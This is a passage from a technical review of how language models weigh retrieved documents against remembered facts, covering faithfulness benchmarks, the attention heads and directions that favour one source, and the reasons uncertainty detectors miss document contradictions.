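Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a when the model has read c, and p(a | q) is the average of that probability over all the contexts considered. The susceptibility of the entity is the average persuasion score:

χ = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c)

Both are in nats, and both are 0 if the context makes no difference to the answer.

Take two equally likely documents, one giving 1998 and the other 2001, and suppose the model considers only those two years. For Google, say the model puts 0.9 on 1998 after reading the first document and 0.7 after reading the second. The average is 0.8 on 1998 and 0.2 on 2001, so

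ψ(2001 document) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ −0.093 + 0.122 ≈ 0.028

The same calculation gives 0.037 for the 1998 document, and the susceptibility is the average of the two scores, about 0.032. For an invented company, the model might put 0.9 on whichever year the document gives. Each document then has a persuasion score of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368, so the susceptibility is also 0.368, more than ten times Google's.

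In the Google case, the document that agrees with the model's memory has the higher persuasion score. The score measures how far a document moves the model from its average answer, not whether the model follows the document over its memory. It is useful for comparing entities but can't replace a count of how often documents override memory.

Du and colleagues estimated the scores on Pythia, a family of open models, using 600 short contexts for each of 122 relations, such as a country's official language. Susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and in 61 with yes-or-no questions. It also fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was only −0.23. The estimates are rough because they use only the probabilities of the next token, and two different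 answers can begin with the same token.

### When the task calls for memory

In all of these experiments, the model answers a question about a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicts the same and changed the instructions. In one task the model only had to copy the relevant sentence. In others it had to answer from the passage alone, from memory while ignoring the passage, or from both combined.

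To find out which answer a model held in memory, they asked it in several wordings whether each of two competing answers was right. They kept a question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then gave the model a passage that supported the accepted answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage gave a dance party as the cause of the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos.

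The newest model tested, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, made errors in both directions. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its memory. When told to use only its memory, it was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Conflicts made little difference to the copying task, so the models could evidently find the relevant sentence but had trouble turning it into an answer.

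The memory-only result of 33.7% shows that GPT-5.2 often used a passage it had been explicitly told to ignore. The result is not quite a measure of lost knowledge, because the plausible contradictions are real alternative answers from the source datasets, and some may be as good as the model's own.

The passage-only result is less certain for at least one of the smaller models. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B did much worse with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. But when Sun and colleagues varied the strength of the instruction, the model did better with contradicting passages under all three wordings. Their figures for this task contradict their statement that the pattern held.

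Models used as judges had a similar problem. One passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and a model's answer repeated the advice. GPT-4o was asked only to check whether the answer agreed with the reference answer, which was that home treatment is possible, but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Any model that scores faithfulness may likewise be checking answers against its own memory.

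### Documents with gaps and contradictions

A document may also fail to settle the question. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) includes such cases among its nearly 5,000 questions, which are divided into three sets. In the counterfactual set, the context contradicts common knowledge. In the unanswerable set, it is on topic but lacks the needed detail, and in the inconsistent set, different documents support different answers. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests that includes FaithEval, a model passes by following the false premise in the counterfactual set, answering "unknown" in the unanswerable set and reporting a conflict in the inconsistent set.

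*Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses the last two sets and relates them to legal work, gives an example of an unanswerable question. The question is whether more people drove alone or carpooled in 2009, but the context has 2009 figures for people who drove alone and only 2015 figures for carpoolers. A model that ignores the difference in years would compare the two numbers anyway.

In 2024, the best models from different developers scored between about 30% and 77% on the three sets combined. Bang and colleagues report that models often fell back on common knowledge in the counterfactual set, answered unanswerable questions confidently, and missed subtle contradictions. Newer models were not always more faithful. These scores are two years old, and current models would probably do better.

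A combined score also mixes abilities that can work against each other. A model that always picks some answer from the document may do well on the counterfactual set and fail the other two. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by giving each question two passages, one that contains the answer and a nearly identical one with the key information removed, replaced or blurred. A model will fail on the second passage if it always answers, and on the first if it always declines.

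The pairs also show a use of memory that ordinary tests miss. When a document says Google was founded in 1998 and the model answers 1998, the answer could have come from the document or from the model's memory. If the model still answers 1998 when the year is missing from the document, it is using its memory.

### Unfaithful steps behind faithful answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a step can contradict the document even when the final answer is right. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in small models. Other researchers use "faithful" for a separate property, which is that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

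A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged every sentence of the reasoning against the passage. The researchers also removed steps to find the ones that mattered most to the answer. On news questions the results were:

| Share of cases | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answer | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| All key steps faithful | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| All steps faithful | 6.0% | 28.4% |

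The bottom row looks worse than it is, because one unfaithful sentence fails the whole chain. If each sentence in a 20-sentence chain were faithful 87% of the time, independently of the others, only about 6% of chains would pass. The figures for key steps are a fairer comparison, but they are still well below those for answers.

To test whether the bad steps caused harm, Nie and colleagues took cases with a right answer and an unfaithful step, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about that step. These questions caused errors 59% of the time on the DeepSeek model and 49% on the Qwen model. For each case, though, they kept whichever of five questions caused the most errors, so the results show that the errors can surface but don't measure how often they would in normal use. They also found that training that rewarded only the final answer made the reasoning less faithful.

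On average across five question sets, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave faithful answers 20 percentage points more often than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gap between steps and answers could be much smaller in frontier models, but these experiments don't test that.

### Should the document always win?

A document can be wrong, out of date or malicious. Wu and colleagues mention Google's search summaries, which told people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved a joke. If a page gives ten times the correct dose of a drug and the model gives the correct dose from memory, *ClashEval* counts this as a success, but FaithEval's counterfactual set would count it as a failure. A model's score on either test therefore depends partly on a decision about what the model is for.

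The argument for deferring to documents is that memory is usually less accurate. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. Even if wrong documents always led to wrong answers, always using the document would beat always using memory as long as about half of the documents were right. For drug doses, where GPT-4o answered more questions correctly from memory, about two-thirds would have to be right. Most document collections that people would deploy are surely more accurate than that. The argument is weaker when someone is planting false documents, or when one wrong dose does far more harm than several unhelpful answers.

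A model could also decide case by case. Wu and colleagues had the model answer with and without the document, ranked each answer's probability relative to its usual range, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This cut the rate at which GPT-4o chose a wrong document over a right memory from about 61% to 21%, but raised the rate at which it kept a wrong memory over a right document from about 4% to 17%. (The published figures are half of these, apparently because they average over both kinds of case.) At these rates, the method improves accuracy only if the document, rather than the memory, is wrong in more than about a quarter of such conflicts. That is common in a test full of altered documents but probably rare in a company's own files.

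Methods that simply increase reliance on the document have the same trade-off. Sun and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a contradicting passage helped models that were supposed to use the passage and hurt those that were supposed to use memory. Such methods can also work least well when the document contradicts the model's memory, which is when they are most needed. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises the probability of tokens that appear in the source. With Mistral-7B, the best version reached 60% accuracy when the document agreed with the model's memory, but only 36% on altered passages like those of Longpre and colleagues.

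In many uses the model doesn't have to choose. It can report that the document gives 2001 and add that, as far as it knows, the real year is 1998. The reader then learns what the document contains and has a reason to check it. *Task Matters* includes a similar task, in which the model must present both answers from two conflicting passages. GPT-5.2 scored about 60 out of 100 on it when both passages were plausible. A faithfulness detector could still flag the best reply as an error, since nothing in the document supports 1998. To avoid that, the detector would have to distinguish claims the model attributes to the document from claims it openly adds from memory.

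## How do documents and memory compete inside the model?

Counting answers shows which source a model followed, but not how the model selected it. To study that, researchers delete, strengthen or replace one part of the model's computation while it runs and check whether the answer changes.

Each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. The model's final score for a token, called its logit, is therefore a sum of contributions from all these parts, apart from a rescaling step. This design makes it easier to calculate how much a single head adds to the logits of "Warsaw" and "London".

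### Recalling an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts without a document in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 unfinished sentences per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that the model completed correctly.

A model begins recalling facts about a subject as it processes the subject's name. To see what a hidden state contained, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the state into scores for words, as the model does after its last layer. The method is less reliable in early layers. For "Iron Man", the top words in an upper layer of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the output of early feed-forward layers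 to zero cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

The last position of the sentence, where the answer will appear, receives information about the relation ("is owned by") before information about the subject. Blocking its attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

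Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the answer. In 68.2% of the sentences, the answer was the top token in at least one layer's attention output, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward output. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so the heads were doing more than passing on an already prominent word. In roughly a third of these cases, some head had the link between subject and answer in its own weights, which means that attention heads store facts as well as feed-forward layers.

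*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as a sum of several partial contributions, so no single head has to get the answer right. For a sentence about which sport someone plays, some heads read from the relation and promote many sports at once, while others read from the person's name. The right answer scores highest because both kinds of head add to it. Individual heads can also promote things unrelated to the question.

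### Copying an answer

If "The capital of Poland is London" comes before the question, the model can produce "London" without knowing anything about Poland. Attention heads known as induction heads match the current text to an earlier stretch and raise the logit of whatever came next. This copying also works for an invented country. A head could presumably attend to the wrong city in a long document, which would cause a misreading without any influence from memory.

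Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced copying and recall in GPT-2 XL by blocking attention between pairs of positions. The last position took in information from the question first, then from the document in the middle and late layers. When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the city in the document made the remembered answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name there made it less probable. The model can therefore also recall Warsaw from the document's mention of Poland, even when the document names a different city as the capital.

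They also gave the model two sentences, one with the true capital and one with a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the answer from the sentence that agreed with its memory instead of recalling it from the country's name. This may partly explain why the chat models that Xie and colleagues tested kept their answers much more often when one passage supported those answers.

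### Heads that favor one source

When the two answers conflict, some heads may promote the remembered answer and others the document's. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for such heads with 62,992 prompts that paired countries with the wrong capitals. Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, gave the document's city 26% of the time and the remembered one 43% of the time. The researchers calculated how much each head contributed to the two cities' logits and picked one head, out of 384, that consistently favored the remembered city. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the document to 86.2% and cut the share from memory to 4%.

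This is a large effect for one head, but the negative multiplier turns the head's support for "Warsaw" into opposition rather than just removing it. The result shows that the head can control the answer, but it probably overstates how much the head affects the answer in normal use. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only to 50%.

The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, a set of facts on many subjects. It reduced both answers from memory and answers from the document, and the model gave more answers that matched neither. Yu and colleagues concluded that the head carries knowledge of geography and has no general role in distinguishing true from false.

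Jin and colleagues removed heads outright and found more general effects. They located "memory heads" and "context heads" using questions about capitals, then removed the ones that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Across eight models, this raised answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on capitals, and answers from the document from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing the same heads also worked on other kinds of fact. For LLaMA2-7B the results were:

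| Prompts | Answers from memory, before and after favoring memory | Answers from the document, before and after favoring the document |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, one-sentence context | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |
| Capitals, context rewritten as a longer text | 95.5% → 98.0% | 4.0% → 73.4% |
| Official languages | 18.8% → 73.7% | 80.3% → 99.9% |
| Countries | 52.9% → 76.9% | 46.8% → 94.7% |
| Continents | 30.9% → 90.5% | 69.1% → 99.4% |

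The second row is the most relevant to people who work with real documents. The model almost never used the longer text, and telling it to didn't help (it then used the text in 2.2% of cases). Removing some heads made it use the text in nearly three quarters of cases. Evidently the model could have used the document's answer all along, but other parts of the model outweighed it. Jin and colleagues did not test what else the removed heads do, so the method may damage other abilities.

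### Winning by lowering the other score

A remembered answer can beat one copied from the prompt because its own logit rises or because the copied answer's logit falls. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, distinguished these possibilities using 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small repeated the false answer 96% of the time, while Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer, "Apple", 30% of the time.

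The heads that favored "Apple" attended mainly to the word "Google" in the prompt, as the copying heads did, but they lowered its logit and did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Two heads accounted for about 70% of all the opposition to the copied answer in GPT-2, and removing both cut the rate of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying those two heads' attention to "Google" by five instead raised the rate to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia had the same result.

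In these models, memory can win when some heads read the document's answer and make the model less likely to repeat it. But the prompts are artificial. The word "Redefine" suggests that the model should accept the false statement, so the correct continuation is arguably "Google". The heads may just reduce needless repetition, which would be useful in ordinary text, and have no connection with truth.

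### Doubts about the two kinds of head

Most of this evidence comes from models that were small even at the time. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that attention heads were far less specialized in Llama-3.1-8B. If specialization keeps declining with size and newer training methods, a large current model may have no small set of identifiable memory heads.

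A head's role can also change with the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), compared the same heads on prompts without a conflict, prompts with a swapped name and prompts with a coherent contradicting passage. A head could favor memory in one setting and the document in another, depending on the hidden states produced by earlier layers. Interventions that helped individually could also cancel out when combined. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) takes these results to mean that even a slight change in the degree of conflict can reverse a head's role, and that the single-head result of Yu and colleagues therefore does not generalize well.

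The same head can pass on either a remembered answer or one from the document. A head that reads a city from the word "Poland" will pass on Warsaw if earlier layers have written Warsaw there, or London if attention to the document has already written London there. The label "memory head" therefore describes what a head did on one set of prompts, and a detector that relies on a fixed list of such heads could fail on other kinds of documents. However, Jin and colleagues' results show that some heads keep their roles across a fairly wide range of facts, at least in models of that generation.

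### Directions that set reliance on the document

Another approach looks in the hidden states, rather than the heads, for a direction that controls which source the model uses. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder and colleagues built pairs of prompts that shared a document and question and differed only in whether the model should follow the document or its prior knowledge. By comparing these, they found a single direction that works as a "knob" for how much the model relies on context. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) steers the same choice with features from sparse autoencoders, the method Ferrando and colleagues used to find signals for known and unknown names.

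Steering shows that pushing hard on a direction can change a model's answer, but the model might settle ordinary conflicts in some other way. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying how authoritative a false claim sounded. A high-authority prompt might read "The grass is definitely purple", while the low-authority version would call the same claim an unverified rumor. They first used prompts in which the claim was true and averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two wordings. This gave an "authority direction" for each layer that was unrelated to conflict.

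Pushing along this direction in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B made the model follow false rumors 76% of the time, up from 14%. Pushing the other way cut the rate for confident false claims from 90% to 6%.

The more informative test used only values that occur naturally. If s is the direction, scaled to length 1, then z = s · h measures how far a hidden state h lies along it. The researchers gave the low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority partner,

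h′ = h + (z_high − z_low) s

and left everything else in the hidden state alone. They did the reverse for the high-authority prompt, repeated both swaps at eight layers, and measured how much of the difference in behavior disappeared:

C = [(p_L′ − p_L) + (p_H − p_H′)] / (p_H − p_L)

Here p_L and p_H are how often the model follows the document for low- and high-authority prompts, and p_L′ and p_H′ are the same rates after the swap. C was 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

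Shih and colleagues describe this as reproducing 30% to 68% of the shift that authority causes, which overstates the effect. C adds the movements of both rates, so it is 100% when they meet in the middle and 200% when they swap completely. With natural rates of 90% and 14%, a C of 68% would bring them to about 64% and 40% if both moved equally, which is about a third of the way to a full swap. The direction does influence the model's choice, but most of the effect of authority must come through other mechanisms or through directions that the method missed.

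The direction also depends on the subject. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions gave a C of 57%, while one learned from questions about color gave 9%. The gap between reading and steering was even wider for facts about countries and US states. A direction learned on one set distinguished high from low authority on the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But intervening along it changed the model's choice by at most 0.04, compared with a natural difference of nearly 0.5. These interventions changed one layer at a time, so they were weaker than the eight-layer swaps. A probe can therefore read a property very accurately from a place where changing it barely affects the answer.

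### Do the two signals suppress each other?

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, published in 2025, examined what happens to the answer the model doesn't give. An ordinary probe detects one fixed property, so it can't be used to find "London" in one prompt and "2001" in the next. The researchers added special tokens that mark the item to look for, and trained a small addition to the model to process them. They could then follow any named item from layer to layer.

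Brink and colleagues found that recalled and copied information moves between positions through distinct sets of attention heads. Heads compete for attention only within each kind of knowledge. When the recalled and copied answers conflict, traces of both persist across the layers. When they agree, they build up together, and the size of the build-up determines their influence on the output. The researchers read this as evidence that the two signals coexist "rather than competing via direct suppression".

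If that is right, a suitable probe might help detect contradictions by finding the document's 2001 inside a model that is about to answer 1998. But a trace of the document's date could persist and still have lost most of its influence on the answer, and several other results suggest suppression.

The heads found by Ortu and colleagues directly lower the copied answer's logit. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies a related effect in "entropy neurons", which are known to change how concentrated the output probabilities are. According to the summary in *MemoReason* (2026), these neurons help suppress copying from the context, and disabling them changes how the model behaves when the context conflicts with its memory.

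*CoRect* (2026) gives an example of what it calls parametric suppression. The middle layers strongly favored the correct answer, "111", but its rank dropped sharply in the final layers and the model answered "5". This doesn't by itself show that anything suppressed "111", because the same pattern would appear if the late layers only added more to "5". According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), earlier work on ReDeEP, a detector that monitors copying heads, found both kinds of failure, with copying heads losing the content they attended to and feed-forward layers adding too much from memory.

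A document can also suppress a model's memory, but how well it does so can depend on whether the question uses text or a picture. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested models that accept both. A prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then ask where the tower is, either naming it or showing a picture of it. The models answered from memory much more often with pictures. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% of the time if it showed the building. The gap varied a lot between models and questions, and was close to zero in most of the results for birth years.

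To explain this, the researchers blocked the positions of the building's name from attending to the false statement. The three models they examined then shifted strongly towards memory. The statement might normally write its own answer over the name, or it might stop the feed-forward layers from recalling the true one. When the researchers kept the block in place but restored the feed-forward outputs from a normal run, most of the shift disappeared. This suggests that attention to the document normally suppresses recall at its first step, the enrichment of the name.

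With pictures, blocking attention to the statement made little difference. The models seem to need more layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then the feed-forward layers have already supplied the remembered facts. When the researchers fed the picture's hidden states from late layers into the first layer, answers from memory fell to nearly the same rate as with names.

These models are fairly small, and the analysis focuses on the three kinds of question with the largest gaps. The result about names could well apply to text-only models, but the experiments don't show that. The effect would also depend on the document coming before the question. Attention only reaches back to earlier tokens, so a document placed after the question can't change the hidden states of the name in the question or hold back recall there.

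Paraselli and colleagues found suppression early in the network, at the positions of the name, while Ortu and colleagues found it late, at the position of the answer. Both results allow for some trace of the losing answer to survive elsewhere, which is all the 2025 study directly measured. There is reasonable support for the claim that the two kinds of knowledge take largely separate routes, but the stronger claim that neither suppresses the other looks wrong as a general rule.

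### What a settled conflict leaves behind

Suppose that only two answers are in play, that recall adds m to the logit of "Warsaw" and that copying adds d to the logit of "London". The probability of "Warsaw" is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − d))

Without a document, m might be 4 and d would be 0, so P is 98.2%. If a document adds 3 to "London" and changes nothing else, P falls to 73.1%, and the conflict shows up as uncertainty. But if m is 7 when d is 3, P is 98.2% again. m could be higher because the memory is stronger, or because the document mentions Poland, which gives the model another place to recall Warsaw from.

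Token probability depends on the difference between m and d, so it does not reveal either value separately. Repeated sampling would not reveal the conflict either, since about 98 of every 100 answers would be "Warsaw" with or without the document. Hidden states might still distinguish the two cases if both signals survive in them. If one signal has suppressed the other early on, the evidence of a conflict could be faint or missing there too.

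This suggests that a model that follows the stronger of two signals may show no sign in its output that they disagreed. If so, uncertainty signals should catch conflicts where memory and document are nearly balanced, but miss cases where a much stronger memory signal overrides the document. This hypothesis needs to be tested on real networks, which are far more complex than the sums above.

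## Why can a model be certain while it contradicts its document?

Suppose the document says Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998. If the model is asked nine more times with the same document in the prompt and answers 1998 every time, semantic entropy is 0, so a detector that flags high entropy won't flag the answer.

Zero entropy is weak evidence that an answer is right, even without a document. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked two models general-knowledge questions in Chinese and English, and separately analysed the questions where all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC is exactly 0.5). The published figures imply that about 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong in Chinese and about 25% in English, compared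 with about 23% and 14% for the larger ERNIE-21B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, Cho and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.115 nats for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. The maximum for their five samples is 1.61, so both were close to unanimous.

Ma and colleagues suggest using the logits directly. Turning logits into probabilities discards their overall size, since logits of 10 and 6 give the same two probabilities as 20 and 16. Averaging the logits of the sampled answers raised the AUROC on the unanimous questions from 0.5 to between 0.59 and 0.67. This could help when logits are low because the model had little training data on a subject. But a model has seen Google's founding year many times, and there is no obvious reason for that year's logit to be low just because a document gives a different one.

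### Spread and contradiction

Uncertainty signals measure how spread out a model's answers are, but detecting a contradiction requires comparing an answer with the document.

Suppose two documents are identical except that one gives 1998 and the other 2001, and the model relies entirely on memory, assigning 98% probability to 1998 and 2% to 2001 in both cases. Any score calculated from these probabilities alone is then the same for both documents, even though the second contradicts the model's answer.

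To register the difference, a score needs a second set of probabilities. Let p be the model's probabilities and r those of an ideal reader who puts 98% on whichever year the document gives. The entropy of p is 0.098 nats with either document. The divergence between model and reader is

KL(p‖r) = Σ p ln(p/r)

The divergence is 0 with the 1998 document. With the 2001 document, it is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.02) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ 3.74 nats. It detects the contradiction, but nobody can calculate r without reading the document.

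Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, makes a similar argument about long answers written from memory, with a stronger model in place of the ideal reader. The disagreement over a token x is δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln r(x), and its average square splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = KL(p‖r)² + Var(δ)

Both parts depend on r, so a detector that reads only p can at best use something that correlates with them. Chakrabarti found that this works better for some errors than for others. In runs of consecutive false claims, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims than on the first, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. After writing something false, a model goes on to write text that fits it, with little uncertainty. A summary that contradicts its document early on might continue in the same way, though Chakrabarti didn't test documents.

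The argument from identical probabilities shows only that a model *can* contradict its document without any uncertainty. Real models rarely ignore a document completely, and experiments are needed to find out how often its influence shows up as uncertainty.

### A test on two kinds of error

Hajji and colleagues compared detectors on errors that come from missing knowledge and errors that involve a passage. They used six open models, each with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. For missing knowledge, they asked about facts from Wikipedia and about things that don't exist. For passages, they used the unanswerable questions in SQuAD-v2 and two sets from FaithEval, one with passages that contradict common knowledge and one with passages that contradict themselves. They sampled ten answers per question for semantic entropy and one nearly deterministic answer for the single-run methods.

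Semantic entropy was the best detector of errors from missing knowledge. On the passages, it and the other sampling methods did poorly, and methods based on attention did best.

These are versions of RAUQ, which Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. They noticed that a few attention heads normally attend strongly to the previous token of the answer, and that this attention tends to drop when the model writes something wrong. For example, when they asked Llama-3.1-8B what the king is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII, it said a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and one head's attention to the previous token fell sharply at "falcon".

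RAUQ first selects, in each of the middle layers, the head with the highest average attention from each answer token to the one before it. It then goes through the answer and gives each token a confidence:

c₁ = p₁

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, aᵢ is the selected head's attention from it to the previous token, and α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, the token's probability and the previous confidence are both 0.9, and the attention is 0.6, then the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.61. With an attention of 0.1 instead, the new confidence is about 0.25. A layer's uncertainty is the average of −ln cᵢ over the answer, and the RAUQ score is the highest value among the layers. If α is 1, attention has no effect and the score is equivalent to perplexity, a standard measure based on the average log probability of the tokens.

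The method needs only one run of the model and adds less than 1% to the running time. In the same comparison, semantic entropy made the running time more than five times as long.

The attention in RAUQ goes to the answer's own previous token, not to the document. Hajji and colleagues therefore tried replacing aᵢ with the average attention from token i to all the tokens of the input, on the theory that a model that pays little attention to its input is probably relying on memory. For Qwen2.5-7B on the passages that contradict themselves, the results were:

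| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Perplexity | 0.504 |
| RAUQ | 0.709 |
| RAUQ with attention to the input | 0.722 |
| RAUQ with attention to all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing. Attention to the input adds only 0.013 to ordinary RAUQ, so the case for using it is much weaker than it looks from the table.

Even that gain may have little to do with the document. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so the average over an input of m tokens can't exceed 1/m. For a 500-token input, that is at most 0.002. The attention term in the formula then almost vanishes, and every confidence after the first is close to α pᵢ. For an answer of N tokens, the score becomes approximately

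(average of −ln pᵢ) + ((N − 1)/N) ln(1/α)

The left-hand part is the logarithm of perplexity. The rest depends only on the length of the answer. When α is 0.5, it is 0 for one token, 0.55 for five and 0.66 for twenty. Perplexity alone was no better than guessing here, so much of the improvement could come from the length of the answers. This is plausible because a good reply in this test reports a conflict, while a bad one names an answer. Hajji and colleagues attribute the tie between the last two rows to low attention values, but they report no check on length.

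They also chose α from nine values by comparing AUROC on the test benchmarks. This probably can't explain a lead of 0.2 over perplexity, but it makes small differences between the variants hard to interpret. When they combined all the datasets, RAUQ and perplexity both scored 0.784 on the same model.

A more basic limit is that these test items are unlike the Google case. If a passage gives both 1998 and 2001, a model that answers 1998 has failed to report a conflict, but it hasn't replaced the document's answer with its own. The set with passages that contradict common knowledge is closest to an override, but its results appear only in combination with the other two sets. The experiment is good evidence that semantic entropy can fail when the error involves a passage, but it provides little evidence of how well RAUQ would detect overrides. There is reason to doubt that it would detect them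 well, because when Vazhentsev and colleagues looked at wrong answers that RAUQ had scored as certain, most were common misbeliefs, which a model also recalls firmly.

### What a document does to uncertainty

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) came closer to testing overrides in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. They set out rules for how uncertainty should change when a retrieved document enters the prompt. Under one rule, uncertainty should rise if the model gives the same answer with and without the document, and the document contradicts that answer. For instance, if a model names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium, and still does after reading a page that names Old Trafford, it should at least be less sure of its answer.

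The researchers tested Llama2-chat and Mistral-7B on 3,000 questions from each of three sets, sampling ten answers per question. Uncertainty usually fell when it should have risen. On PopQA with Llama2-chat and a standard search method, semantic entropy in these cases fell from 4.16 to 3.55. (The values can exceed ln 10 because the researchers used the probabilities of whole answers instead of counting samples.) Another signal, roughly a count of the different meanings among the samples, fell from 2.45 to 1.34, so the answers agreed with each other more when the model had the document. With a second search method, semantic entropy rose in only 32% to 36% of such cases, depending on the question set, whereas a signal that moved at random would rise in half.

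Even irrelevant documents often made the models more certain on average. For Mistral-7B on PopQA, an irrelevant document lowered semantic entropy from 5.66 to 3.73. Perhaps any passage, relevant or not, narrows the range of wordings and answers that the model produces.

The main test has a weakness. Soudani and colleagues assumed that each document contained the right answer, so they counted it as contradicting the model whenever the unchanged answer was wrong. Search results often lack the right answer, so some of these documents presumably did not contradict the model's answer. The results were similar when a separate model judged whether the document contradicted the answer. But with relevant documents that the researchers selected by hand, semantic entropy fell only from 4.39 to 4.11, which was not statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that contradiction does not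 raise uncertainty than that it lowers it.

A detector that only handles answers written with documents can work without a rise in uncertainty, as long as contradicted answers score higher than supported ones. Among unchanged answers on PopQA, the contradicted ones did score slightly higher, with an average semantic entropy of 3.55 against 3.21. So there is a weak signal, at least in these older models.

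The repair that Soudani and colleagues propose shows what was missing. They multiply the uncertainty by

1.20 − 0.05 s − 0.05 r₁ − 0.90 r₂

where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, r₁ is how well the document supports the answer given without it, and r₂ is how well it supports the answer given with it. A separate fact-checking model supplies r₁ and r₂. The researchers searched for the weights that worked best on validation questions, and nearly all the weight went to r₂, the comparison between the document and the final answer. With Llama2-chat, this raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions. It would not rescue the unanimous answer about Google if entropy came from counting samples, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

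Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, studied the opposite of an override, where the model follows a false document. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct one and with the misleading one. The researchers then selected the questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage. In these cases the model's memory evidently conflicted with the document, and the model followed the document.

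They measured uncertainty from the K highest logits a₁ to a_K at each token, as

K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

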